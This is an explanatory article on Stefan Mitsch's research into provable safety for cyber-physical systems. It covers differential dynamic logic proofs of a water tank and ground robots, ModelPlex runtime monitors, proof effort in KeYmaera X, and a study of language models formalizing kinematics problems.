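# Stefan Mitsch on the limits of provable safety guarantees for cyber-physical systems

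## What a formal safety guarantee says

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, train, robot or aircraft, in which software controls a physical process. Engineers mostly gain confidence in these machines by testing them. They can also use formal verification, in which they describe the machine in mathematics, write a formula that defines "safe", and prove, with a computer checking each step, that the machine as described never leaves the safe states. Such a proof covers infinitely many situations, which no test programme can do. But the proof is about the description, and much of Stefan Mitsch's work concerns how far it also applies to the real machine.

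Mitsch is a computer scientist at DePaul University in Chicago. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from Linz in 2011, posts at Carnegie Mellon University from 2012 and the move to DePaul in September 2023. At Carnegie Mellon he became a major developer of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover (a program that helps people build proofs and checks them) for cyber-physical systems. According to the lecturer notes for a 2016 KeYmaera X tutorial, his colleague André Platzer introduced the logic behind the prover and led its development. Most of Mitsch's research is joint, and he is the sole author of only three papers on the publication list that DePaul hosts. The evidence for his own views is in his papers and in the abstract of a 2018 talk, *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*. These deal with particular machines and proofs, and don't establish his position on AI risk in general.

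### A water tank as a program

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains the method using a water tank. A controller reads the water level x from time to time and sets a flow f, which is positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it. The level must stay between 0 and a maximum m so that the tank does not overflow.

They write the tank as a hybrid program, a formal model that combines the controller's discrete decisions with differential equations for the physics. One control cycle, α for short, runs through these instructions in order:

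- `f := ∗` sets the flow to any real number whatever.
- `?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)` is a test, which discards every run whose flow lies outside the stated bounds.
- `t := 0` starts a stopwatch at zero.
- `{x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}` is the plant, where the physics takes over.

The free choice of f and the test together let the controller pick any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε. In the plant, the level changes at rate f and the stopwatch runs at rate 1. The water may flow for any length of time while both conditions after the "&" hold, namely that the level is not below empty and that no more than ε seconds have passed since the controller last acted. The star in α∗ repeats the whole cycle any number of times, including zero.

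The upper bound on the flow makes the design safe. The controller will act again after at most ε seconds, so the flow into the tank may be at most (m − x)/ε, the rate that would use up the remaining room, m − x, in that time. Mitsch and Platzer start with a simpler rule that allows any flow from −1 to 1, assuming that the pipes carry at most one litre per second each way, but that rule allows inflow even when the tank is full. The interval from −1 to (m − x)/ε is the tank's control envelope, the set of control choices that the proof shows to be safe in each state.

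Leaving the choice of flow open makes the result more useful, because a single proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, whether it fills the tank gently or as fast as it can. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a controller which never uses more than half the permitted inflow is safe for this reason, as is one that runs more often than every ε seconds. The proof does not cover a controller that runs less often than that. Open choices are also useful in modeling traffic. As Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, nobody knows exactly when the car in front will brake, so a realistic model has to allow for all the possibilities.

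### The formula and its proof

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic in which Mitsch and Platzer state and prove safety claims about hybrid programs. The typical claim has the form φ → [α∗]ψ. Here φ is the starting condition, ψ is the safety condition, and the square brackets mean "after every run of". For the tank it becomes:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [α∗] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

In words, if the level starts between empty and the maximum and the control period is positive, then the level is between empty and the maximum after every run of the tank program, whichever permitted flows the controller picks and however many cycles go by. This also rules out the tank overflowing partway through a run and draining before the end, because the plant may stop at any instant, so every instant is the end of some run.

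Nobody could check these runs one at a time. The proof reaches all of them through a loop invariant, a condition J that meets three obligations:

- φ → J. The invariant holds at the start.
- J → [α]J. If the invariant holds before a control cycle, it holds after every possible run of that cycle.
- J → ψ. Wherever the invariant holds, the system is safe.

This is mathematical induction. If a condition holds at the start and each cycle preserves it, it holds after any number of cycles, so a finite argument about a single cycle proves it for unlimited time.

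For the tank, J can simply be the safety condition, 0 ≤ x ≤ m. It holds at the start by assumption and trivially implies safety, so it remains only to show that one cycle preserves it. Suppose a cycle begins at a level x₀ between 0 and m. After t seconds the level is x₀ + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise, so it stays at most m. If f is positive, the level is highest at the end of the longest possible cycle, when it reaches x₀ + f·ε. Since f is at most (m − x₀)/ε, that level is at most x₀ + (m − x₀), which is m. The lower limit holds whatever the controller does, because the plant's condition x ≥ 0 excludes every run in which the level would fall below empty.

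With m = 1 and ε = 2, the values that Mitsch and Platzer use in a simulation, and a current level of 0.6, the remaining room is 0.4, so the largest permitted flow is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If the controller picks that flow and the full two seconds pass, the level reaches 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, the maximum. At the controller's next turn, the upper bound is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so it can hold the level or drain but not fill. This is safe within the model, although the margin is zero. A flow of 0.3 would have taken the level to 1.2. Under the simpler rule, which allows flows of up to 1, the level could have reached 2.6, and the attempt to prove that each cycle preserves J would have failed.

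The safety condition does not always work as its own invariant. Platzer's standard example is a bouncing ball, where the safety claim is that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ H on the ball's height x is not an invariant, because a ball moving upward at height H satisfies it but violates it a moment later. The invariant must also include the velocity v. Platzer uses 2gx = 2gH − v² together with x ≥ 0, where g is the strength of gravity. The equation expresses conservation of energy, and it implies x ≤ H because v² is never negative.

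The ball example also shows that a proof requires explicit assumptions. Platzer's first version of the claim assumes only that the ball starts at height H, and it is false because somebody might throw the ball upward. The version he proves adds that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls it down. He also assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, to keep the algebra short.

### What the proof takes as given

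The tank theorem holds for every tank size, every positive control period and every sequence of permitted choices, while testing covers only finitely many cases. In *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Mitsch grants that engineers understand testing well and can use it to estimate risk statistically. But he notes that autonomous systems would need unrealistically many test runs to reach the required confidence. According to a US National Science Foundation award abstract for Mitsch's train-protection project, engineers make conservative decisions because of the limits of testing.

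The theorem's guarantee depends on the model and the formula, including the formula's starting condition. If the tank's level starts at 1.1 and the maximum is 1, the left side of the arrow is false. The whole formula is then true whatever happens next, so the theorem gives no assurance that the tank is safe.

The guarantee also depends on the equations. Writing x′ = f assumes that the water follows the command exactly. Mitsch and Platzer call this idealised, since it ignores disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. The control period matters just as much. In the worked case, the level is at 1.2 when a controller acts one second late.

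The guarantee also depends on how the formula defines safety. This formula requires only that the level stay between 0 and m, so a tank that stays empty forever satisfies it. dL can also express that a system can reach a goal, using a second operator, ⟨α⟩, which means "after at least one run of α", but that is a separate claim and needs its own proof.

A safety proof shows that the system in the model behaves as claimed, but it does not show that the model matches the real system. Platzer points out that renaming the proved model `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it again would not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, which lose speed at every bounce, even though the proof contains no error. In the abstract of his 2018 talk, Mitsch writes that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off".

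### What a proof can tell an engineer

In the 2022 paper, Mitsch argues that models and proofs can also serve as explanations for the people who have to approve a train or an aircraft. A "yes" alone would be of limited help to them. The loop invariant is the clearest example because it describes in one line the region that the system never leaves. Provers can also keep the invariant as a parameter, so a certifier can try alternatives within the same proof and see how the safety argument might be strengthened.

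Proofs also separate what the controller must do from what is assumed about the plant. To show that a controller followed by a plant is safe, one can look for an intermediate condition that the controller must establish and that is enough for the physics to stay within bounds. In the tank, that condition is a level between 0 and m and a flow of at most (m − x)/ε. If a real tank overflowed, an engineer could use this condition to determine whether the controller chose a flow that violated it, or whether the water or the clock departed from the model.

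When a system faces an opponent or an unpredictable neighbour, the proof provides a strategy. Mitsch's example is vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, where the proof identifies instructions such as climbing with at least a certain upward acceleration when the intruding aircraft is in one region and descending when it is in another.

A computer-checked proof may run to millions of steps, and nobody will read them all. Mitsch suggests presenting the proof in layers, with "induction, using this invariant" at the top and the basic axioms at the bottom, so that a reader can expand only the steps that look doubtful. The proposal seems sensible, but the paper reports no trial of it with engineers or certifiers, and Mitsch treats the best way to present proofs as an open question.

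He also warns, more briefly than the point deserves, that "proofs may succeed for the wrong reasons", for instance because the model leaves out important behaviour. This could easily happen with the tank. Suppose someone adds x ≤ m to the plant's conditions, next to x ≥ 0. The model then contains no run in which the tank overflows, so any controller passes, even one that leaves the inlet open permanently. The proof is still correct, because the formula is true. The condition x ≥ 0 has the same form and rules out levels below the lower limit in the same way, but it is harmless only because a real tank cannot hold a negative amount of water. The logic treats the two conditions alike, so someone who knows about tanks has to judge which of them is realistic.

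Mitsch holds that some gap between the model and the true system always remains, however detailed the model is. The theorem therefore supports claims about a real water tank only if the tank behaves in ways the model allows and its sensors are good enough to tell whether it does. Somebody also has to be able to finish the proof, which is easy for a tank and much harder for a train, and the software that checks the proof has to be correct.

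## When a proof about a model applies to the real machine

Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* addresses the gap that always remains between a model and the real machine. Proving that the machine never does anything the model excludes would close this gap, but it would require an exact description of the machine, which nobody has. Mitsch and Platzer settle for having a computer check, while the machine runs, whether its current behaviour fits the model.

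ModelPlex, the method the paper is named after, addresses this with monitors. A monitor is a formula about measured values and control decisions that a computer evaluates in every control cycle. If the formula is false, the system switches to a fallback control action that has been proved safe in the model, which for the water tank is draining.

### Why obvious warning signs come too late

The simplest monitor checks the safety condition itself and raises an alarm when the water level passes the maximum m, but by then the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) acknowledge in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that this approach can work in ordinary software, because a program can suspend itself and leave the error to the surrounding code. The controller of a physical process cannot go back and try something else.

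The loop invariant is hardly better. For the tank, it is the same as the safety condition. In other systems it is stricter and would fail earlier, but the proof covers only cycles that start inside the invariant, so once the machine is outside it, not even the fallback is proven safe.

The invariant also leaves out facts that a monitor needs. Suppose the tank from the earlier example has m = 1, a control period ε of 2 seconds and a level of 0.6, and a faulty controller has just set the flow to 0.3. The level is between 0 and 1, so both the safety condition and the invariant hold, but two seconds later the level is 1.2. To prevent this, a monitor has to check the level, the flow and the clock together.

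### Three monitors

The controller monitor compares each of the controller's decisions with the control envelope before the decision reaches the valves. For the tank, it checks that −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. At a level of 0.6, the upper limit is 0.2, so a flow of 0.3 fails the check and the fallback replaces it before it can do damage. The controller's own code needs no proof, because the monitor checks every decision.

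The model monitor runs at the start of each cycle, before the controller. It compares the last two samples and checks whether the model has a run that leads from the first to the second. Write x for the previous level, x⁺ for the current one, f⁺ for the flow that was in force and t⁺ for the time since the last sample. The tank's model monitor is then:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
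```

The first part is the control envelope again. The equation is the solution of the tank's differential equation, and the remaining parts are the plant's conditions on the level and the clock. KeYmaera X derives this formula from the model by proof. It starts from the claim that at least one run of the control cycle leads from the old values to the new ones, and simplifies that claim until only arithmetic remains. The formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of seeing `t := 0` in the program and requiring the elapsed time to be zero, forgetting that the clock then runs. They prove that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive samples passes the model monitor, then every sampled state is safe.

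When the model monitor's check fails, the fallback starts, but the physical deviation has already happened. Suppose the level is 0.6, the controller sets the permitted flow of 0.2, and a faulty valve adds another 0.05 that the model does not include. The level rises at 0.25 per second and reaches 1.1 by the next sample, instead of the predicted 1.0. The model monitor detects the difference and starts the drain, but too late to prevent the overshoot.

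The prediction monitor is there for this case. Like the controller monitor, it runs between the decision and its execution. It uses a second version of the plant with a tolerance δ, in which the level may change at any rate between f − δ and f + δ, and checks that the invariant survives everything this looser plant could do before the next cycle. For the tank the upper limit on the flow becomes:

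```
f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ
```

With δ = 0.05 and a level of 0.6, the limit drops from 0.2 to 0.15. If the extra inflow occurs, the level reaches 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, and the tank is exactly full. When the tank is full, the limit is −0.05, so closing the inlet is not enough and the controller has to drain.

An inaccurate gauge requires a similar correction. If the reading can be off by 0.05, a reading of 0.6 may mean a true level of 0.65. That leaves room for 0.35, so the largest safe flow is 0.175, assuming no inflow disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer build several such corrections into one version of the tank, where the gauge may be off by u, the clock may run slow by a fraction c, and the water may flow in up to d times as fast as commanded. The upper limit on the flow is then (m − reading − u)(1 − c)/(d·ε).

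Putting expected errors into the model also reduces unnecessary alarms. A monitor built from the exact model fails if the level is 0.99 when the equation gives 1.00, so on a real tank it would trigger the fallback constantly. The looser model also lets the tank drain arbitrarily fast, so a leak, which cannot cause an overflow, no longer sets off an alarm.

They tested the controller monitor and the model monitor in a simulated tank with a two-second control period. The controller repeated an aggressive flow setting for its first three cycles. By the third cycle, at t = 4 seconds, the setting was unsafe, and the controller monitor rejected it before it took effect. The fallback drained the tank and normal operation resumed. From t = 12 to t = 14, the simulation added an unmodelled inflow of 0.05. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command itself was fine, but the model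 monitor detected it at t = 14 and the fallback kept the tank safe.

The second rescue depended on the controller having reduced its flow at t = 12 and on the disturbance, as Mitsch and Platzer note, being small enough for a fallback at t = 14 to work. The same inflow of 0.05 overflows the tank in the worked case above, where the controller uses the whole envelope. The simulation did not include a prediction monitor, so it demonstrates detection more than guaranteed safety.

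### The bound that somebody has to supply

The limit of 0.15 rests on the assumption that the extra inflow never exceeds 0.05. No monitor can establish this, because monitors have data only from the moments when the sensors take samples. Suppose the level surges from 0.6 to 1.1 and falls back to 1.0 within two seconds. Both samples fit the model, but the tank has overflowed between them. Sampling more often helps only if there is a limit to how fast the water can move.

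A more cautious controller does not solve the problem either. Even if it drains at the full rate of 1, an unmodelled inflow of 2 fills the tank from 0.6 in less than half a second. Mitsch and Platzer write, "Unbounded deviation from the model between sample points just is unsafe". They connect this to a known result about computing which states a system can reach, which is that checking individual points gives no reliable error margin without a known bound on the rates of change. Without a bound, their monitors still detect deviations at the sample points and start the fallback at the earliest opportunity. They call this best-effort mitigation and distinguish it from guaranteed safety.

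The engineers who know the pipes, brakes or sensors have to supply the bound δ. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) suggest taking such numbers from experiments or from a component's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver. They add that if the bound holds only with some probability, the guarantee does too. The method seems to me to rely most on ordinary engineering judgement here, because if δ is wrong, the proofs are still valid but they don't protect the tank.

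The fallback also depends on the bound. In the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery. The first shows that replacing a bad controller decision before it takes effect keeps the machine inside the invariant. The second covers deviations in the physics, and it assumes that the fallback begins at the last sample that passed and that the physics follows the model from there. A real fallback begins one sample later, after the deviation, so the theorem shows only that an earlier intervention would have worked, not that the actual one will.

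Researchers have recently tried to act between samples. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) place an enforcer between a controller and the machine. It can suppress or delay commands and insert new ones between two clock ticks. In their example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, and the enforcer's rules forbid acceleration when the gap is under 100 metres. The enforcer delays one acceleration command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres, and inserts a braking command at about 10.67 seconds, when the controller has sent nothing.

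This narrows the gap between samples, but the enforcer uses differential equations to calculate when to step in, and the example assumes that the car in front holds a constant 50 km/h. If that car braked hard between two observations, the inserted command could come too late. Sarwar and colleagues compute reachable states while the car drives and report minimal overhead, whereas ModelPlex does the computationally heavy reasoning beforehand, so the running machine only has to do arithmetic.

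### What the sensors cannot show

Sensors can't give the true values of many quantities in a model. A gauge reading only approximates the true level. A car's controller commands an acceleration, but if the wheels slip, it can only estimate the real acceleration afterwards from the change in speed. An aircraft has to estimate an intruder's speed. A monitor that needs the true values therefore cannot run on a real machine.

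The monitors in the 2018 paper check whether some true values behind the sensor readings could fit the model, rather than whether the readings themselves fit. For a slipping wheel, the monitor checks whether any actuator effect within the stated tolerance explains the other measurements. For a sensor with error at most Δ, it checks whether some true value within Δ of the first reading can evolve, under the model, into a value within Δ of the second. This assumes that the sensors work to specification. Mitsch and Platzer leave broken sensors and outliers to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect and correct such faults.

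A pass therefore means only that some set of true values consistent with the readings would fit the model, and the actual values may be different. To guarantee safety, the method also requires a proof, done in advance, that the controller's choices will maintain the invariant for every true value compatible with the next reading.

In the tank example, suppose the gauge error is 0.05, the reading is 0.6 and the flow is 0.175, as earlier. If the physics follows the model, the true level after two seconds is at most 1.0, so the next reading can be as high as 1.05. But the true level could be 1.1 when the gauge reads 1.05, so a pass does not rule out an overflow from some unmodelled inflow. For a pass to imply safety, the highest reading the model allows must be 0.95. This limits the true level to 0.9 and reduces the maximum flow from 0.175 to (0.9 − 0.65)/2 = 0.125.

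Comparing only two readings at a time can also miss a large drift that builds up in small steps. Suppose a model assumes that an intruder aircraft flies at constant speed and that the sensor error is at most 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so the sequence 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 passes at every step, even though no constant speed is within 0.1 of both 0.45 and 0.75.

The remedy is for the monitor to carry its bounds on the speed forward from one reading to the next. After the first reading, the speed must be between 0.35 and 0.55. The second reading allows 0.5 to 0.7, which narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.55. The third allows 0.65 to 0.85, so no speed fits all three readings and the monitor's check fails. The monitor needs to store only the current lower and upper bounds, and ordinary variation in the readings tends to tighten them over time.

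In simulations with randomly injected disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With sensor error, 6% of the steps that the tank's monitor let pass contained a violation that the error hid. These figures come from simulated runs of 50 cycles each, so they are weak evidence of how often error in a real gauge would hide a fault.

### Robots among moving obstacles

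The ground-robot study applies the same reasoning to a machine that shares its space with others. The robot drives forward along arcs, and in each cycle it may brake, stay where it is if it has stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate if there is enough room. Obstacles may move in any way, up to a maximum speed V.

No controller can prevent every collision under these conditions, because an obstacle can always run into a stationary robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. For a robot with speed v, maximum acceleration A, braking power b and control period ε, the distance to every obstacle before it accelerates must exceed:

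```
v²/(2b)  +  V·v/b  +  (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))
```

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The third covers the control period, when the robot may still be accelerating, and the extra braking this requires.

The study then adds one kind of uncertainty at a time. An error in the measured location adds directly to the distance. For an error in the measured speed, the controller uses the highest speed compatible with the reading. For unreliable actuators, it assumes full acceleration now and weakened braking later, as when a robot speeds up on good ground and then has to stop on a slippery patch. For a robot and obstacles that both move at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the formulas give these distances:

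| Situation | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Obstacles never move | 0.60 m |
| Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 1.70 m |
| The same, with a location error of 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| The same, with a speed error of 0.1 m/s instead | 1.92 m |
| The same, with brakes at half strength instead | 3.30 m |

Weak brakes matter far more here than poor location data. Each kind of uncertainty has its own theorem, so a robot with all three kinds would need a separate proof that covers them together. The speed theorem still assumes that the robot can always detect when it has stopped.

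This kind of caution makes robots slow. A robot with 0.25 metres of clearance at a door may pass at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at 0.12 m/s if obstacles can approach at 1 m/s, given the same acceleration, brakes and control period. In another configuration, with a control period of 0.1 seconds and obstacles at 2 m/s, the permitted speed is zero.

Passive safety also permits a robot to stop directly in the path of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. The theorem still holds because the robot is stationary when they collide. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. This also requires knowing the obstacles' minimum braking power and maximum reaction time. If the obstacles brake at 1 m/s² and react within half a second, the required distance in the second row of the table grows from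 1.70 to 2.70 metres.

A third variant suits robots that cannot see behind them. Under passive orientation safety, the robot is responsible only for collisions with obstacles that were visible when it chose its curve, and it must be able to stop within the area it could see. This is reasonable on a road with lanes, where drivers behind are expected to keep their distance. But a vehicle can hit the moving robot from behind without contradicting the theorem.

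## Proof effort and the software that must be trusted

In the case studies that Mitsch and Platzer used to test ModelPlex, the proof that a ground robot avoids collisions took 3,350 steps, while the proof for a water tank took 38. A theorem prover carries out most such steps itself, but no algorithm can decide every safety claim about hybrid programs. Mitsch and Platzer (2017), in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, conclude that a verification tool must let engineers contribute what they know about the design. Bohrer and Platzer, in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), describe this need for human input as a tradeoff for an expressive logic. Tools that compute reachable states need less human help, but they accept fewer kinds of model or approximate the physics.

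### Where the effort goes

Somebody has to find the loop invariant, which may look as different from the safety claim as the bouncing ball's energy equation does. Differential equations can need invariants of their own. The tank's equation is easy to solve, but the solution for a robot driving in a circle, with x′ = −y and y′ = x, involves sines and cosines, which make the arithmetic much harder. The prover can avoid solving such equations by using a differential invariant, a condition that the equations preserve. Somebody has to think of using x² + y² here, but checking it takes one line. Its rate of change is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x, which is zero, so the robot's distance from the centre never changes.

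After these steps, only arithmetic over the real numbers is left. For the tank, the prover has to show that x + f·t ≤ m for all values that the model permits. A method called quantifier elimination can decide any such formula built from polynomials, but Davenport and Heintz showed in 1988 that its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. If the number of steps grew as 2^(2ⁿ) for n variables, three variables would take 256 steps and five about 4 billion. Solvers often do far better than the worst case, but engineers still have to simplify difficult formulas by hand.

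The ModelPlex case studies show how much the effort varies:

| System | Variables and constants | Differential equations | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | solvable | 38 |
| European train control | 16 | solvable | 193 |
| Speed limit control | 9 | solvable | 410 |
| Cruise control | 11 | solvable | 969 |
| Ground robot | 14 | not solvable | 3,350 |

The train model is the largest but needed fewer proof steps than cruise control, so model size alone is a poor predictor of proof effort. These counts come from KeYmaera 3, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and are not comparable with step counts from other provers.

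The same study shows how much time an unverified shortcut can add. KeYmaera 3 produced monitors full of repeated conditions, so Mitsch and Platzer simplified them with Mathematica, a commercial algebra program. Since nobody had verified that simplification, KeYmaera 3 then had to check the result. The check took about 300 times as long as generating the monitor for the speed limit controller, and more than 75 times as long for cruise control. KeYmaera X proves each step while it builds a monitor, so it needs no check afterwards. It produced the robot's controller monitor in about the time that KeYmaera 3 needed for generation alone.

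### Ways to make proofs cheaper

Abstracts on the publication list at DePaul University describe several ways to reduce proof effort. Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues (2019) divide a machine into components that run in parallel, prove properties of each one separately, and partly automate combining the results into a proof about the whole machine. People still have to choose the components and state what each must guarantee, including how quickly its controller reacts. For freight trains, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) first verified a general symbolic model, then substituted the detailed formulas for slope, curvature, air brakes and resistance, so they did not have to repeat the proof with those details.

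Pegasus, a tool by Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, searches for invariants of differential equations by combining several existing methods. KeYmaera X checks what Pegasus finds, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not make a proof wrong. Sogokon and colleagues still call generating these invariants automatically one of the biggest practical obstacles to automating safety proofs.

*CESAR* (2023), by Kabra, Laurent, Mitsch and Platzer, automates the design of the control envelope. The engineer supplies the available actions, such as accelerating and braking, along with the differential equations, the safety condition and the known assumptions. The algorithm fills in the condition under which the controller may choose each action and finds a matching loop invariant. It starts from the states in which repeating one fixed action forever is safe, then looks for less restrictive solutions.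 It may add assumptions if the given ones are too weak, and someone must then check that the real machine satisfies them. In 2026 the same four researchers extended the approach to hybrid games, in which an opponent, such as another driver, makes some of the choices.

Results from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, show how far automation has come. KeYmaera X attempts each example in three modes: with a human-written proof script, with hints such as invariants, and fully automatically. The table gives the number of examples proved, from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

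| Examples (total) | Script, 2025 / 2026 | Hints, 2025 / 2026 | Automatic, 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small designs (61) | 60 / 60 | 52 / 49 | 50 / 50 |
| Nonlinear differential equations (141) | 107 / 101 | 96 / 56 | 59 / 85 |
| Games (3) | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Case studies (8) | 8 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

Full automation improved from 42% to 60% of the examples with nonlinear equations. The hints column fell from 96 to 56 because KeYmaera X no longer tries full automation when a user's own script fails. The computers and arithmetic solvers also changed between the two years, so small differences mean little.

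Automation did not improve on the case studies, which cover trains, aircraft and robots and are closest to real use. Scripts proved all eight in an average of 9.2 seconds in 2026, but the reports count only the time to run the scripts, not the time people spent writing them. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the recent improvements have not yet helped with case studies. They hope that language models can help turn scripts for single examples into general automation, and they point to *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), which Mitsch co-wrote.

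Their 2026 report also includes a more realistic water tank from the documentation of Simulink, an engineering tool. No single invariant worked for its differential equation, so people split the equation into three modes, one for filling and two for draining at different rates, and wrote invariants for each. The prover HHLPy then generated more than 690 proof obligations, and its solvers proved all of them automatically.

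### Language models that write the model

Someone has to write the model before anything can be proved about it. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can do this. They asked it to express each of 20 hard undergraduate problems about moving objects as a formula in differential game logic, which extends dL to games. KeYmaera X's parser reported syntax errors, and the language model had up to three chances to fix them. A checker then worked out the answer each formula implied and compared it with the textbook's.

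OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. These figures count the best of five attempts, so they overstate what a user could expect without an answer key to pick out the right one. On six problems, no language model was credited with a success, but the best attempts were too complex for the checker to evaluate and may have been correct.

Kabra and colleagues show how subtle the errors can be with a problem in which a point covers half of a distance at one speed and the rest at two other speeds, each for half of the remaining time. The task is to find the average speed. A plausible formalisation allows the total distance to be zero. Every average speed then fits, so the formula is true whatever the answer. The checker catches this because it has the expected answer. The check still fails after a repair, because the textbook's solution silently assumes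 a nonzero distance and restricts the speeds.

For a new train or robot, which has no textbook answer, Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with measurements from test runs. Reducing proof effort does not replace that comparison, but it can help indirectly by giving engineers time to use a more detailed model or to redo the proof when a measurement contradicts an assumption. It also makes it easier to prove theorems about bad models, such as the tank whose plant rules out overflow by assumption.

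Kabra and colleagues also imagine autonomous machines that formalise unfamiliar situations from camera and sensor data while they operate. A person could not then review the model before the machine relied on it, so runtime checks would matter even more.

### The prover core

An error in the prover could undermine a proof even when the model is good. KeYmaera X limits this risk by separating proof search from proof checking. Search procedures, invariant generators and the user interface can propose steps, but only the prover core can accept them. A bug in the search may make a proof fail or take longer, but it cannot make a false statement pass. Mitsch (2021) explains that a minimal core is easier to get right, and that developers can then safely build convenient features, such as temporarily hiding a formula, outside it.

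The design grew out of experience, which Mitsch and Platzer (2020) describe in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*. The paper compares three provers, released in 2007, 2011 and 2015, that implement closely related logics but share no code. The first, KeYmaera, extended an existing prover for Java programs, which quickly gave its developers a working tool with a good user interface. However, its mechanism for applying proof rules automatically carried surrounding assumptions along, which is harmless for simple rules but dangerous for loops.

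Suppose, for example, that x starts at 0 and a loop repeatedly adds 1 to it. Someone claims that x never exceeds 1 and offers x ≤ 1 as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start, but a cycle that begins at x = 1 breaks it, so the proof should fail. If the prover wrongly keeps the assumption x = 0 while it checks a typical cycle, it considers only the step from 0 to 1 and accepts the false claim. Mitsch and Platzer warn that whoever writes such a rule has to anticipate every context in which the mechanism might apply it.

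KeYmaera X instead starts from a fixed list of axioms, each a concrete formula, and adapts them to a particular model with a single rule, uniform substitution. This puts the delicate checks in one place. They matter because a careless substitution can change the physics. After the assignment `z := y`, the equation y′ = z makes y grow at a constant rate, because z keeps y's initial value. Replacing z with y gives y′ = y, which makes y grow exponentially. If y starts at 1, after two seconds it is 3 under the correct equation and about 7.4 under the incorrect one.

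In a 2017 paper, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues also checked the logic in two general-purpose provers, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). They proved that the axioms and rules of dL's core calculus never lead from true statements to false ones. The proofs don't cover KeYmaera X's code, which could still implement the rules wrongly.

Arithmetic is a larger gap, because KeYmaera X sends its arithmetic questions to outside solvers, Z3 and Wolfram's products, and relies on their answers being correct. Scharager, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) wrote a solver for a restricted class of these questions and proved it correct in Isabelle. When they compared it with four established tools on 378 benchmark problems, they found inconsistencies in some of the tools. The 2026 competition report still describes a verified solver for KeYmaera X as under development.

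### From a proved model to machine code

A proof in dL concerns a model with exact real numbers and open choices, which a processor cannot execute. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a proved model into machine code and proves that each stage preserves safety. In its example, a robot at distance d from an obstacle may drive at any speed up to V if d ≥ ε·V, where ε is the longest control cycle, and must otherwise stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the robot must stop if it is less than 5.5 cm from the obstacle.

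After an engineer proves this model in KeYmaera X, VeriPhy generates a sandbox, a program that runs an untrusted controller under ModelPlex monitors and includes a fallback. To tolerate small sensor deviations, the physics monitor checks an inequality from the safety proof instead of the exact trajectory.

VeriPhy then replaces real numbers with pairs of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound for each value. Comparisons can now be true, false or unknown. If d lies between 5 and 6 cm, then d ≥ 5.5 is unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot as if the answer were false. A proof in Isabelle shows that whenever the integer version gives a definite answer, the same answer holds for the real numbers.

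Finally, VeriPhy produces a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct in HOL4, another general-purpose prover. The compiler translates the program into code for ordinary processors.

Bohrer and colleagues also reduce the trust needed in the first stage. KeYmaera X exports its proof, and a separate checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle, rechecks it. The sandbox proofs run to about 200,000 steps. A compiled version of the checker took 6.5 seconds on the robot example, while they estimate that Isabelle would take days. A false safety theorem would now have to pass both KeYmaera X and Isabelle, unless the error is in the arithmetic.

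The trusted computing base still includes:

- the cores of Isabelle and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and the partly manual translation of definitions between them
- a handwritten parser that reads the exported proof
- the arithmetic solvers
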